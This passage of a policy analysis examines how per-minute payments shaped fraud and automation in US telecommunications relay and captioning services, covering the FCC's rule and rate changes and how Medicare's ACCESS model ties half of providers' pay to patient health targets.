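A more accurate rate would have reduced this profit without eliminating it. At $4.50 a minute, the fund would have paid $270 an hour. After giving a quarter to the organizers and $60 to the interpreter, the provider would have kept about $142. A rate that covers a company's average costs includes a share of the cost of its offices and equipment. That cost doesn't rise when the company handles an extra call, so the company can use that share of the payment to fund fake calls.

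Telephone companies and their customers paid for the fake calls, because they finance the fund. The calls also hurt deaf callers by occupying interpreters who could have been answering real calls.

Other calls had real participants but doubtful value. Some companies hosted remote classes and seminars that people attended through video relay. These and similar sessions generated as many as 232,000 minutes in the second half of 2009 and cost the fund at least $1.4 million. Some participants may have learned something, but the FCC thought it highly likely that the companies arranged such sessions solely to generate minutes.

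### AT&T and the overseas callers

In text relay, a deaf person types messages over the internet, and a communications assistant reads them aloud to the hearing person. Criminals abroad abused this service in a different way, using it to order goods from American merchants with stolen credit cards.

This was no secret. *DOJ Claims ATandT Let Crooks Abuse Program for the Deaf* (Maisto, 2012) cites a 2004 interview in which a call center worker at another company, MCI, estimated that 60% to 80% of calls were scams. The scams lasted 30 to 90 minutes, much longer than genuine calls. At the later rate of $1.30 a minute, an hour-long scam would have earned the provider $78, compared with $6.50 for a five-minute pizza order.

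From 2009, the FCC required companies to verify each user's name and mailing address. In 2012, the government joined a lawsuit that accused AT&T of evading this requirement because it feared losing call volume. Corporate Crime Reporter's *AT&T to Pay $3.5 Million to Settle False Claims Act Case* summarizes the allegations. AT&T first used postcards, which verified only a fraction of users. It then switched to a looser online system, and new registrations rose from about two a day to between 40 and 100. The company accepted users with names such as "jhgfajhs" and billed the fund for their calls.

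The Justice Department claimed in *United States Files Lawsuit Against AT&T in Telecommunications Relay Services Fraud Case* that fraudulent foreign callers accounted for "up to 95 percent" of AT&T's call volume. News reports said that only 5% of the calls were legitimate, but the government's 95% was a maximum. When the case ended in November 2013, the government alleged that as much as 80% of the calls AT&T billed over two years were ineligible. The parties settled, so no court tested either figure.

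AT&T replied that FCC rules required it to complete every call from a customer who claimed to be disabled. That may explain why its communications assistants did not hang up on suspected criminals, but not why the company registered people under nonsense names.

AT&T paid $3.5 million to settle the lawsuit. It had already paid $18.25 million to end a separate FCC investigation, without admitting wrongdoing (Associated Press, *FCC says AT&T agrees to $18.25 million settlement*, 2013). The two payments totaled $21.75 million, not much more than the $16 million or more that AT&T had received for the service (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. alleges fraud in AT&T Internet calling service for the deaf*, 2012). A penalty of that size is a weak deterrent for a company that thinks it has a good chance of not getting caught.

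Viable had to recruit and pay its callers, but AT&T's overseas callers had their own reasons to stay on the line, so AT&T could profit simply by not checking who they were.

### What the FCC changed

The FCC rewrote the video relay rules in 2011 and again in 2013. Most of the new rules responded to a specific abuse.

| Abuse | New rule |
|---|---|
| Uncertified companies ran call centers and shared the revenue | Only companies with FCC certification may supply interpreters or run call centers (2011) |
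| Unsupervised interpreters helped with fake calls from home | Interpreters may not take calls at home (2011) |
| Interpreters gained from handling more minutes | Companies may not base pay or schedules on minutes or calls (2011) |
| Callers left the line open | The interpreter must end a call after five idle minutes, with exceptions for emergencies and callers on hold (2011) |
| People abroad who barely knew sign language placed run calls | The fund does not pay for calls from abroad, except from US residents who register their trip before leaving (2011) |
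| Companies arranged training sessions to generate minutes | The fund does not pay for calls to these sessions (2011) |
| Companies enrolled ineligible users | Companies must check every caller against a central database (2013) |

The rule on interpreters' pay is especially relevant to other services. The FCC suspected that bonuses for minutes had caused a substantial amount of the fraud, so it stopped companies from passing that incentive on to interpreters, though it kept paying the companies themselves by the minute. Private Medicare plans, by contrast, can pass on to doctors their incentive to record more diagnoses.

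Companies must also log each call automatically, including its start and end times, the phone numbers and internet addresses involved, and the interpreter. They must keep the logs for five years and submit to audits, and a senior executive must swear that the bills are accurate. An auditor can use the logs to find a caller who hangs up and immediately calls again, but not to judge whether two people had a reason to talk, because the logs do not contain the conversation.

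Users give the database their name, address, date of birth and the last four digits of their Social Security number, and declare that they are eligible. A central administrator verifies their identity. The FCC expected the database to cost about as much as an existing one, whose startup and first year had cost $1.5 million, less than a tenth of what Viable's executives admitted taking. The database confirms that a caller is eligible but cannot detect whether the caller is being paid to make a pointless call, so the FCC still needed the other rules.

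The fraud subsided, although prosecutions and lower rates may have contributed as much as the new rules. Some improper billing continued. In 2017, two relay companies, Purple and CSDVRS, agreed to a $9.1 million settlement, according to the Benton Institute's *FCC Settles Investigation Of Relay Service Providers* (2017).

### Faster answers and tiered rates

Under this payment rule, even an honest company can save money by employing fewer interpreters and making callers wait, because it earns nothing while an interpreter waits for a call. The FCC limits this with a speed-of-answer standard, which for years required companies to answer 80% of each month's calls within 120 seconds. A company that received the same number of calls every day could answer every call late for six days of a 30-day month and still comply, if it answered all the others on time.

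In 2013 the FCC raised the standard, in stages, to 85% of calls answered within 30 seconds, measured daily. Sorenson sued, and in 2014 the appeals court struck down the new standard and restored the old one. The FCC had claimed that faster answers would cost nothing extra, but it had no evidence for this, and Sorenson had told it they would cost more. The court left the FCC free to try again if it estimated the extra labor cost and raised the rates to cover it.

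The standard covers only how quickly an interpreter answers. Accuracy is harder to check, because a deaf caller usually cannot hear how the interpreter voices their signs. In January 2026, the FCC asked whether companies should add automatic captions of the interpreter's speech, which would let callers compare the words with what they had signed.

Sorenson also challenged the tiered rates, which pay less per minute as a company's volume grows. Large companies can spread their fixed costs over more calls, so a single rate would either overpay them or drive small companies out. Sorenson argued that the tiers rewarded less efficient competitors. The FCC agreed that the tiers were inefficient but wanted to keep several companies in business until it could introduce competitive bidding. The court accepted this reasoning.

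The FCC still sets the rates itself. For the year starting July 2026, it pays companies with up to 1 million minutes a month $8.61 a minute. Larger companies receive $6.96 a minute for their first million minutes and $4.35 for each additional minute.

The tiers support competition but create two problems. An extra minute, real or fake, earns a small company about twice as much as a large one, so small companies have more to gain from inflating volume. The rates also appear to penalize growth. If a company expanded from 1 million to 1.1 million minutes a month, its revenue would fall from $8.61 million to about $7.4 million, and it would need almost 1.4 million minutes to recover the loss.

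### The cost of the checks

Honest users have to give personal information to a database before they can make relay calls. Consumer groups warned that people would object. The FCC replied that it already collected similar details from low-income people who receive subsidized phone service, and it required privacy protections. Companies may now serve new users for up to two weeks while the administrator verifies them, but the fund pays for those calls only if the users are verified.

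Compliance also costs small companies more per minute, because much of the cost does not depend on volume. If certification, record-keeping and audits cost $500,000 a year, they add about 4 cents a minute for a company with 1 million minutes a month and 42 cents for one with 100,000. The FCC lets companies recover reasonable compliance costs from the fund, and the higher rate for small companies helps cover them.

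The ban on home working also excluded interpreters who could not work at a call center. The FCC began a trial of home working in 2017 and in 2020 permanently allowed it for up to half of a company's minutes. During the pandemic, it suspended this limit and the ban on using interpreters from uncertified contractors.

The FCC's *Video Relay Service Improvements* (2024) relaxed both rules permanently, mainly because interpreters were scarce. Interpreters at home may now handle up to 80% of a company's minutes, and contractors up to 30%. Home interpreters need one year of experience instead of three. The FCC had received no evidence of fraud in the three years without the contracting ban. This is encouraging, but the ban may still have been necessary in 2011, when companies had no central database to check callers against.

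In January 2026, the FCC asked whether it should remove the 80% limit as well. It also proposed that companies file compliance reports on request instead of every year. But it has kept the identity checks and the ban on paying interpreters by the minute, and the ban now covers contractors too.

The FCC has therefore relaxed its control over where interpreters work and who employs them, but it still checks that callers are real. Those checks are hard to give up when a service is free to users and a fund pays for each minute. Relay users never see a bill, so someone else has to look for the false charges that a paying customer would notice.

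Employees can sometimes notice fraud and report it. Constance Lyttle, a former communications assistant at AT&T, started the lawsuit over text relay and received $525,000 from the settlement. Software now handles some text relay calls on its own, at $2.27 a minute, and no communications assistant is on those calls to report fraud.

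## Captioned phone calls when speech recognition replaced people

Between 2021 and 2023, software took over most of the work on internet captioned calls in the United States. For most of that time, the relay fund paid the same price per minute whether or not a person helped with the captions. Captioning companies report their costs and minutes to the FCC every year, so the public record shows how much automation saved and who kept the savings.

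The FCC approved the service for payment in 2007. A communications assistant usually produced the captions by *revoicing*, or repeating the other party's words into speech recognition software. The software then had to recognize only the assistant's speech, not that of everyone a user might call. In 2018 the FCC ruled that companies could use software to transcribe the other party directly, without an assistant. In 2020 it began certifying companies that rely on software alone.

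### One price for two ways of captioning

Before 2018, the fund paid captioning companies the average price that state programs paid for a similar service. This came to about $1.95 a minute in 2017–18, according to *TRS Providers*, a table of rates from RolkaLoube, which administers the fund. The FCC found that providing captions cost much less than that and began to base the rate on costs. It totals the expenses its rules allow companies to recover, adds a 10% margin, and divides by the total number of minutes. By July 2021 the rate had fallen to $1.30.

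Under this method, a company with below-average costs keeps the difference, so it gains by finding a cheaper way to produce captions. According to the FCC's July 2024 order on captioning rates, companies' allowable expenses in 2023 averaged $0.60 a minute for ASR-only captions and $1.04 for assisted ones. The FCC had considered a separate ASR-only rate in 2020 but decided it had too little cost data, so it paid $1.30 a minute for both kinds.

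| Year | ASR-only share of minutes | Average cost per minute, both kinds | Average payment per minute | Payment above cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2021 | About 15% in July | $0.93 | $1.36 | 46% |
| 2022 | 43.5% | $0.83 | $1.30 | 57% |
| 2023 | 74.6% | $0.72 | $1.30 | 81% |

By December 2023, software alone produced about 85% of captioned minutes. Average costs had fallen by 21 cents a minute in two years, while the payment had fallen by 6 cents, so the companies kept most of the saving.

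At 2023 costs, a company earned $0.70 on each ASR-only minute and $0.26 on each human-assisted minute. It therefore earned 44 cents more for each minute it moved from a person to software, regardless of caption quality. The FCC also worried that such a wide margin would encourage fraud. As of January 2026, the central database that checks video relay callers was not yet accepting captioning users' records.

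These margins overstate the companies' profits, because they leave out expenses that the fund does not cover. The largest dispute concerns captioning phones, which companies may give away at their own expense. ClearCaptions and CaptionCall asked for higher rates partly to recover this cost. The FCC refused, objecting that the phones are expensive, do not last long and work with only one company's service, which makes it harder for users to switch companies.

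Captioning companies also spent about 9 cents a minute on marketing in 2023, or 13% of their allowable expenses, and this spending had grown substantially since 2020. As in video relay, companies cannot compete on price, so they may compete through advertising and free phones. Engineering and research together were the fourth-largest expense, behind subcontractors, marketing and operations support. These expenses help explain why captions still cost $0.60 a minute without a human assistant.

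### How much of the switch users wanted

Users' preferences contributed to the change, along with the companies' profits. The FCC says users increasingly picked ASR-only captions when they had a choice. Some may have liked getting captions sooner, since revoicing adds a step.

Not every company let users choose between an assistant and software captions. In December 2023, assistants handled a substantially larger share of minutes at companies that let users choose than at companies that chose for them. This suggests that some users received software captions when they would have preferred a person, though people who wanted an assistant may already have moved to the companies that offered one. The FCC published only the direction of the difference, so its order can't be used to calculate how many minutes were affected.

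The FCC concluded that a single rate gave companies a substantial incentive to limit human assistance, even for users who preferred it. The companies' accounts support this. An assisted minute cost them 44 cents more than an automated one in 2023, and they expected the difference to widen to 67 cents in 2024. At those projected costs, they would have lost 2 cents on each assisted minute.

### Two prices and the incentive that remains

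In November 2024, the FCC began paying separate rates for ASR-only and assisted captions. Average costs plus a 10% margin came to $0.69 a minute for ASR-only captions and $1.35 for assisted ones. The FCC introduced the assisted rate immediately, but feared that cutting the rate for ASR-only captions by 47% at once would disrupt both kinds of captioning. It decided to lower the ASR-only rate in three steps, to $1.17, $1.05 and then $0.95, where it stays until June 2029. The assisted rate rises each year with an index of employers' labor costs. It was $1.40 in 2025–26 and is $1.45 in 2026–27 under the FCC's June 2026 order.

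The table shows what a company would earn per minute under each set of rates. It is only an illustration, because it combines newer rates with old costs. The middle columns use the costs companies reported for 2023, and the last two use their 2024 projections of $0.65 for ASR-only captions and $1.32 for assisted ones.

| Rates (ASR-only / assisted) | ASR-only margin, 2023 costs | Assisted margin, 2023 costs | ASR-only margin, 2024 projection | Assisted margin, 2024 projection |
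|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $1.30 / $1.30 | $0.70 | $0.26 | $0.65 | −$0.02 |
| $1.17 / $1.35 | $0.57 | $0.31 | $0.52 | $0.03 |
| $1.05 / $1.40 | $0.45 | $0.36 | $0.40 | $0.08 |
| $0.95 / $1.45 | $0.35 | $0.41 | $0.30 | $0.13 |

A company earns more from assisted captions than from software alone only when the two rates differ by more than the two costs. In 2026–27 the rates differ by 50 cents per minute. At 2023 costs, which differed by 44 cents, the new rates reverse the old incentive. But at the costs companies projected for 2024, which differed by 67 cents, a company still earns 17 cents more per minute by using software alone.

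Neither set of costs is a good guide to 2026. The 2024 projection may be too high. It implies that assisted captions became 27% more expensive in one year, although their cost had risen by less than 3% the year before. The FCC also says companies tend to overestimate future costs. But a company with fewer assisted calls has to spread the cost of supervisors, training and idle staff over fewer minutes, so part of the increase may be real.

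The 2023 figures are probably too low, because they don't include three years of wage growth. If assisted costs have risen as fast as the index in the rate formula, they are now about $1.15 a minute. The assisted margin would then be about $0.30, slightly below the $0.35 for ASR-only captions. The incentive to replace assistants has therefore probably weakened a lot but not disappeared.

The FCC expected this result. One company asked for a higher ASR-only rate so that software captions would not earn less profit per minute than assisted ones. The FCC replied that they were highly unlikely to earn less at $0.95. It also doubted that companies respond to profit in dollars per minute rather than as a percentage of cost. By percentage, ASR-only captions are more profitable in every row of the table. But dollars per minute seem the better guide to how a company handles a particular call, since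 the call lasts about as long either way.

The FCC kept the ASR-only rate well above cost to protect less efficient companies from a sudden loss of revenue and to leave money for improving the software. But the rate doesn't require companies to spend the extra money on better captions.

### When a person counts as assisting

Because the two services are paid at different rates, the FCC needed a rule for telling them apart. A company can bill the higher, assisted rate only for minutes when an assistant is assigned to one call and is actively working on its captions. The assistant may revoice the call, type the captions, or correct the software's mistakes. If an assistant joins for part of a call, the company bills the assisted rate for that part.

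Minutes do not qualify if the assistant watches several calls at once, divides the time between a call and other duties, or observes the captions (for research, for example) without correcting them when necessary.

The rule discourages some efficient arrangements. One assistant might be able to watch three calls and step in wherever the software performs poorly, but all three would earn the ASR-only rate. The FCC reasons that this resembles general supervision of software. Paying the higher rate for all three calls would also let a company charge for the same assistant three times.

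The FCC also saw that the higher rate might lead companies to add assistants who do little for users. In 2026–27, adding one brings in another 50 cents per minute of captioning. Suppose an assistant earns $15 an hour and captions calls for 40 minutes of each paid hour. The company receives an extra $20 and pays $15 in wages, so it profits if training, supervision and other costs stay below $5, even if the assistant corrects almost nothing.

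Most companies probably can't do this profitably, because assistance costs about as much on average as the extra payment. The FCC was concerned about a low-cost company whose assistants work at home with minimal training and supervision. It told its staff to collect information on how companies hire, train and supervise assistants, and said it might change the rates if companies were adding assistants mainly for the money, without significantly improving accuracy. To establish that, it would need to measure accuracy with and without an assistant.

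### Paying for higher wages

Some assistants earned less than the federal minimum for government contractors, then $17.20 an hour. The FCC thought better pay would probably improve captions. But it doubted that companies would choose to raise wages if it only increased the assisted rate, because captioning, unlike video relay, had no shortage of workers.

Instead, the FCC added a supplement of 21 cents a minute for calls handled by assistants who earn at least the threshold wage. It estimated that the average cost of assisted captions, with the usual 10% margin, would rise by that amount if wages averaged $17.20. The supplement and the threshold both rise with the labor cost index. The FCC's *TRS Fund Administrator Submits Payment Formulas and Funding Requirements* (2026) lists a supplement of 23 cents for 2026–27 and a threshold of $18.38, up from $17.78 the year before.

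The four companies certified to provide assistants can claim the supplement, including for assistants who work for subcontractors. If a company cannot later produce wage records, the administrator can deduct the supplement from its next monthly payment.

This is a practical way to pay for something related to quality when quality itself is hard to measure, because auditors can check a payroll much more easily than a caption. The weakness is that wages may not track quality. The FCC wrote only that the two are "likely" correlated, and it had limited information even on what assistants earned.

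The supplement also increases the reward for adding an unnecessary assistant. In the earlier example, the company could raise the wage from $15 to $18.38 and receive 73 cents more per minute than for ASR-only captions. Forty minutes of captioning would then bring in an extra $29.20 an hour, leaving $10.82 after wages instead of $5.

### Did the captions get worse?

The FCC cites no study that captioned the same calls by people and by speech recognition and compared the results for several years, which would answer this directly. In its January 2026 proposal, it says captions from automatic speech recognition "frequently approach or surpass the accuracy of human captioning" and arrive faster at lower cost. It cites its 2018 ruling and its National Testing Lab, which measures the accuracy and delay of captions from companies and applicants. Software captions generally matched or beat the lab's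 aggregate results for captioning companies on speed or accuracy.

This is good evidence that software alone can produce captions of ordinary commercial quality, but weaker evidence about how software compares with people. The FCC's examples are four companies it certified in early 2024, when most captioned minutes were already ASR-only. If the aggregate results included ASR-only captions, the lab was partly comparing software with software. Captions that match the existing service on speed *or* accuracy could also be faster but contain more mistakes.

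Averages may also hide differences between speakers. In its 2024 order, the FCC notes research suggesting that speech recognition is less accurate for some voices than for others, and that assistants may improve a substantial portion of calls. Revoicing could help because the software transcribes the assistant's voice instead of one it recognizes poorly.

Suppose assistants get 8% of words wrong on every call, while software gets 5% wrong on nine calls out of ten and 25% wrong on the tenth, where it handles the speaker's voice badly. The software has a lower average error rate, at 7%, but on one call in ten it makes about three times as many errors as an assistant would. A user whose mother or doctor has such a voice would have this problem repeatedly.

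MITRE convened a working group in February 2023 to make such comparisons possible. The group's June 2024 report recommended a common testing framework covering accuracy, delay, punctuation and formatting, and information other than speech. It also recommended that companies and researchers be more open about their tests, and that a recognized standards organization turn the work into formal standards. The group did not set a minimum quality for captions, and called for more research before anyone does.

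It is not known whether captions became worse overall. The switch to software probably made them faster and may have made them more accurate on many calls. The best-supported worry is about the other calls, where a person would have helped but the company had a reason not to provide one.

In May 2024, disability advocates proposed a remedy that does not depend on settling the question. They asked the FCC to stop companies from relying on software alone and to let users switch to a human assistant at any point during a call. Users could then decide when the captions were not good enough.

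This would cost the fund little if users switched only when they needed to. Under the 2026–27 rates, a 30-minute call costs $28.50 with software alone and $33.50 if the user asks for an assistant for 10 of those minutes. The companies would bear the larger cost because they would have to keep assistants available for calls that might not need them. Small companies that employ no assistants would have to hire some or find a subcontractor.

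A right to switch would also give the FCC useful information. If users of one company asked for an assistant twice as often as users of another, the FCC would have a reason to test the first company's captions. However, users cannot always tell when words are missing, and a company could discourage switching with a hidden button or a long wait. The FCC said in July 2024 that it was not prejudging the petition. But one reason it gave for refusing small companies a higher rate was that none of those asking for it offered an assistant.

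### Setting prices before standards

Several parties told the FCC that it should decide how to measure quality before it changed the rates. This was reasonable, because a payer that cuts the price of a service without measuring its quality may get a worse service and not notice. An expert for one party also pointed out that nobody knew how much it would cost to meet standards that did not exist yet, so a rate based on past costs might be too low.

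The FCC replied that it did not need a quality standard to conclude that $1.30 was too much for a service that cost $0.60. It also argued that waiting would do harm, because a single rate encouraged companies to use software whether its captions were better or worse. If new standards raised costs, companies could apply to recover the increase, and the ASR-only rate would remain well above costs in the meantime.

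The FCC was right to drop the single rate before it had numerical standards for captions. It was still developing those standards in January 2026, so if it had waited for them, it would have spent at least another fourteen months paying companies extra to replace assistants.

But the critics were right that a payer who knows only the costs cannot decide how much human assistance to buy. If an assistant adds 50 cents to the cost of a minute, the money is well spent when the software misses every fourth word but wasted when the software is nearly perfect. Separate rates can make the two methods about equally profitable for a company, but someone still has to choose the right one for each call. If the user doesn't, the company does, and its choice may depend on a few cents of profit.

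The lack of standards also affected other decisions. InnoCaption, which uses professional stenographers for some calls, asked for a higher rate to cover their cost. The FCC refused, partly because it had no definitive measurements showing that stenographers produce better captions than other assistants. Even if they do, InnoCaption gets no more per minute than its competitors, apart from the wage supplement.

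### Automated text relay at a higher price

Text relay is now going through a similar change. When it is automated, a synthetic voice replaces the assistant who reads the user's messages aloud, and speech recognition produces the text of the replies. In late 2024 the FCC conditionally certified two companies, InnoCaption and Nagish, to provide text relay without assistants. T-Mobile still uses assistants for its text relay service.

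The fund pays much more for the automated services than for the companies' captions, though both use the same speech recognition. In January 2026 it paid $2.197 a minute for text relay and $1.05 for ASR-only captions. Text relay also requires a synthetic voice, which may account for some of the difference, but the FCC has not published separate costs for the automated service.

The high rate is left over from an earlier plan, whose formula the FCC set in 2022, more than two years before it certified the automated services. The rate rises with the same labor cost index as assisted captions, so a company that employs no assistants is paid more when wages go up. RolkaLoube's table shows that the difference between text relay and captions was reversed in 2016–17, when the fund paid $1.30 for text relay and about $1.91 for captions.

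The two services can be hard to tell apart. Someone who has difficulty both hearing and speaking may register for both, and Nagish's app lets users switch between them during a call. The company is providing captions when the user speaks and only reads the replies, and text relay when the user types and the app reads the text aloud. The FCC warned both companies not to bill the relay rate for minutes in which they only transcribed speech.

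At the January 2026 rates, a 30-minute call earned $65.91 as text relay and $31.50 as captions. A company can get the higher rate by recording captioned minutes as relay, which is a form of upcoding. It can also design its app to nudge users into typing when they could have spoken, and then accurately bill those minutes as relay.

In a January 2026 proposal, published in March (Federal Register, 2026), the FCC asks how to prevent this. One option is to pay the caption rate unless the company's records show the user used the synthetic voice. Other options include automatically logging which software was running, setting separate registration rules, and asking users to choose a service when the call begins.

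If such a rule let one use of the synthetic voice qualify a whole call for the higher rate, an app could qualify every call by speaking a short greeting at the start. Counting only the minutes around typed messages would be harder to exploit, but the FCC would have to decide how to count pauses and the other party's replies. Better logs would not stop a company from steering users toward typing. A separate rate for automated text relay, based on its own costs, would reduce the gain from both practices. The FCC says it may consider such a rate in a future proceeding.

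### Withholding pay for poor quality

In the January proposal, the FCC also asks whether to withhold or reduce payment to text relay companies whose software falls below a quality standard until they improve. It left this question open when it set the captioning rates. A milder alternative would require the companies to submit a plan for correcting the problem.

The FCC suggests that text relay might need a stricter accuracy standard than captions. Most caption users can hear part of the conversation and use the captions to fill in the rest, while most text relay users have only the text. A standard would also have to cover the synthetic voice, since a hearing person may misunderstand or hang up on a voice that is unclear or slow to respond. Advocacy and research organizations have raised concerns about how the automated services perform on real calls and have asked for objective measures.

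If the FCC applied the idea to ASR-only captions and withheld 10% of the $0.95 rate, a company that failed the standard would lose 9.5 cents a minute, almost a third of the $0.30 margin in the earlier illustration. The company would gain by improving its captions enough to meet the standard if that cost less than 9.5 cents a minute, but it would have no financial reason to go beyond the standard.

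The result would depend on who runs the tests. The FCC asks whether to rely on an independent tester, the companies' own results, or both. A company that loses money when it reports poor results has a reason to choose easy calls. An independent tester could use a wide range of voices and report the worst results as well as the average, which would help reveal uneven accuracy. The FCC also asks whether to publish the results, so that users could compare companies before choosing one.

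As with captions, the FCC wants to know whether every text relay company should have to offer a human assistant, or whether it is enough that users can go to another company that does. The second approach is cheaper, but it depends on T-Mobile, the only company that still provides assistants, continuing to provide them.

Comments on the proposal closed in May 2026. The text relay payment plan was due to expire at the end of June, so the FCC could have set a lower rate for the automated service then. InnoCaption suggested that the FCC consider separate rates for automated and assisted relay, even though it provides the automated service itself. In its June 30 order, the FCC declined to address the suggestion in that proceeding and extended the existing formula for up to another year.

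The immediate effect was to widen the difference in pay from about $1.15 to $1.32 a minute. On July 1, the rate for text relay rose to $2.271 and the rate for ASR-only captions fell to $0.95. The FCC said the extension was meant to keep the service running while it decides what to do, and it left open the possibility of adjusting the year's payments afterward.

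## Medicare's ACCESS model: half the payment depends on results

The FCC is still considering whether to withhold money from relay companies whose service is poor, but Medicare already does something similar with chronic care. On July 5, 2026, Medicare began ACCESS (Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions), a ten-year voluntary program that pays providers a fixed amount per patient and holds back half until enough patients have met health targets.

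The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, set out the design in its *Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions (ACCESS) Model Request for Applications*. A provider can use video visits, connected devices, apps, AI or ordinary appointments, as long as a physician oversees the care. One of CMS's examples is an AI-guided exercise program for joint pain, supervised by a physical therapist. Like PHTI, CMS decided against adapting fee-for-service to such care because doing so risked inflating volume. Only people in traditional Medicare can join, and they sign up directly with a provider, with or without a referral.

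### The rates

CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets* gives the annual rates that apply until the end of 2027.

| Track | Conditions | First year | Each later year |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Early cardio-kidney-metabolic | High blood pressure, or at least two of abnormal cholesterol, excess weight and prediabetes | $360 | $180 |
| Cardio-kidney-metabolic | Diabetes, moderate kidney disease or disease of the arteries | $420 | $210 |
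| Musculoskeletal | Chronic pain in muscles, bones or joints | $180 | None |
| Behavioral health | Depression or anxiety | $180 | $90 |

Medicare pays 80% of these amounts and patients owe the rest, although a provider may waive the patients' share if it does so for everyone. Other organizations bill Medicare separately for drugs, laboratory tests and scans.

The rates are too low to pay for much human labor. A provider receives at most $15 a month to treat a person with depression. If a therapist costs $90 an hour (an invented figure), a full year's payment covers two hours. In *New Medicare ACCESS model aims to reward results, not volume*, Payerchin (2026) reports that Abe Sutton, who directs CMS's Innovation Center, said the rates require efficient use of technology. The rules don't require AI, but a company whose software does most of the coaching can make money at these rates, while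 a clinic with ordinary staffing probably can't.

### How a provider earns the withheld half

Each target depends on the patient's starting value. For blood pressure, CMS uses the systolic value, the higher of the two numbers in a reading. A patient meets the target by finishing the year below 130 mm Hg (millimeters of mercury) or at least 15 mm Hg below the starting value. In CMS's *Financial Structure and Clinical Performance Webinar* (2026), a patient who starts at 152 must reach 137, one who starts at 140 must get below 130, and one who starts at 126 must stay below 130. CMS had earlier used a reduction of 10 as its example, so the final target is stricter.

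Patients in the two cardio-kidney-metabolic tracks also have a weight target, and those with the relevant conditions have targets for cholesterol and blood sugar. A patient counts as a success only if they meet every target that applies to them and the provider reports the results on time.

CMS then works out the share of a provider's patients who succeeded. If the share is 50% or more, the provider receives everything. If it is lower, CMS uses this formula:

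payment = full payment × (success rate ÷ 50%)

The payment never falls below half the full amount, however poor the results.

If a provider has 1,000 new patients in the first track and all of them stay for the year, Medicare's 80% share is $288 per patient, or $288,000 in total. CMS pays half of this, $144,000, in monthly installments over the first six months and withholds the other half.

| Patients who meet all their targets | Withheld money the provider receives | Total from Medicare |
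|---:|---:|---:|
| 600 | $144,000 | $288,000 |
| 500 | $144,000 | $288,000 |
| 400 | $86,400 | $230,400 |
| 250 | $0 | $144,000 |
| 100 | $0 | $144,000 |

Each additional success between 250 and 500 earns the provider $576, twice what Medicare pays per patient per year, while an additional success below or above that range earns it nothing.

CMS originally planned to start the threshold at 50% and raise it with each year a provider participates. It has since fixed the threshold at 50% for everyone through December 2027, including providers in their second year, and has not set a threshold for later years. If it rose to 60%, the provider with 500 successes would receive $240,000 instead of $288,000.

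### The deduction for care elsewhere

A second deduction applies when patients get the same care from someone else. CMS lists the services it regards as substitutes. Most of them start a new course of treatment, such as a physical therapist's first evaluation of back pain that the provider is already treating. If more than 10% of patients use a listed service, the provider's payment falls in proportion, by up to 25%. In the example, if 500 patients met their targets but 150 used a substitute, the provider would receive 85/90 of $288,000, or $272,000.

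CMS applies only the larger of the two deductions. A provider with 400 successes already loses 20%, so it loses nothing more until over 280 of its patients use a substitute.

The deduction discourages paying twice for the same work, but its list of services is narrow and leaves out ordinary doctor's visits. If a patient's own doctor adds a blood pressure drug and the pressure falls, Medicare pays the doctor for the visit and the ACCESS provider for the result. The list does include a first visit to a dietitian, which Medicare might want a patient with diabetes to have. Patients can still go, but the deduction gives the provider a reason not to suggest it.

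### Blood pressure that falls without treatment

A provider that receives money for improvement gains from a bad starting point. It can get one without cheating, because blood pressure changes from hour to hour. A high reading often combines a fairly high underlying pressure with a bad moment, so people who enroll after a high reading tend to have lower readings later, even if nobody treats them. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. Its expected size is given by

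expected later reading = group average + reliability × (first reading − group average)

Reliability is the share of the variation in readings that comes from lasting differences between people. In a hypothetical group with an average of 140 and a reliability of 0.64, people who first measure 160 will later average about 153, which is nearly half the drop that counts as success.

CMS reduces the problem by requiring the average of at least three readings. If three readings varied independently, averaging them would raise the reliability to 0.84 and cut the expected fall to about 3. The benefit is smaller when a patient takes them all in one sitting, since a stressful morning will raise all three.

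A provider can also exploit the variation on purpose. It has 60 days after enrollment to submit a baseline, and it can submit the final blood pressure at any time from 90 days before the end of the year to 60 days after. Suppose a patient's underlying pressure stays at 145 all year, and three-reading averages vary around it with a standard deviation of 6. If the provider takes four averages at the beginning and submits the highest, then takes ten near the end and submits the lowest, the patient will seem, on average, to have improved by about 15, which is enough to count as a success. An app that asks for another measurement whenever a patient misses the target, and stops once the patient meets it, would lower the final reading in the same way even if nobody planned it.

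The blood pressure cuff must transmit timestamped readings, and CMS doesn't accept typed-in values. Providers must also submit readings every quarter, which don't affect payment but would reveal a patient who improved only on the last day. CMS can demand the device logs and take back money. These rules should deter fabrication, but an auditor would have to read the logs to find a provider that selectively submitted genuine readings. The safeguards for weight are weaker because patients may report it themselves from a home scale.

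Another safeguard covers patients with *white-coat hypertension*, a temporary rise in blood pressure in a clinic. A person can enroll by reporting a diagnosis of high blood pressure, but must leave the program if later readings at home are normal, they take no blood pressure medication, and no other condition qualifies them. A provider that submits those readings may keep up to two months of payments, or $48 from Medicare at the first-year rate. A provider that hides them must repay everything. Letting providers keep some payments reduces what they lose by reporting honestly, but a healthy patient who stays could bring in $288, so the rule works only if providers expect CMS to check. CMS says it may audit providers that enroll many such patients.

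A control group is the best protection against mistaking regression to the mean for the effect of treatment, because its readings regress too. CMS randomly assigns about one in ten people who try to join a track to a group that cannot enter it for 12 months. It will compare their spending, use of care and health with those of the people it admitted. This will help CMS avoid the mistake when it evaluates the program, but not when it pays individual providers, because it doesn't subtract the control group's improvement from a provider's success rate. People in the control group also don't report readings through ACCESS, so the evaluators will need another source to compare blood pressure.

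### Choosing patients who will succeed

Medicare pays the same for every new patient in a track, but some patients have more targets to meet. Someone with only high blood pressure has to meet the blood pressure target and avoid gaining much weight. Someone who also has obesity, high cholesterol and prediabetes has to meet four demanding targets. If each target had an 80% chance of success, independently of the others, 64% of patients with two targets would succeed, but only 41% of those with four. A provider that enrolled only patients with two targets would earn the full payment, while one that enrolled only patients with four would lose 18%.

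*Assessing ACCESS*, from the health policy consultancy McDermott+, lists flat payments that ignore how sick patients are among the features that raised questions for providers and digital health companies. CMS partly addresses this by measuring improvement from each patient's own baseline. A person whose systolic blood pressure starts at 170 has to reach 155, not 130, so a provider has less reason to turn away people with very high blood pressure. Measuring from a baseline does not help people with several conditions.

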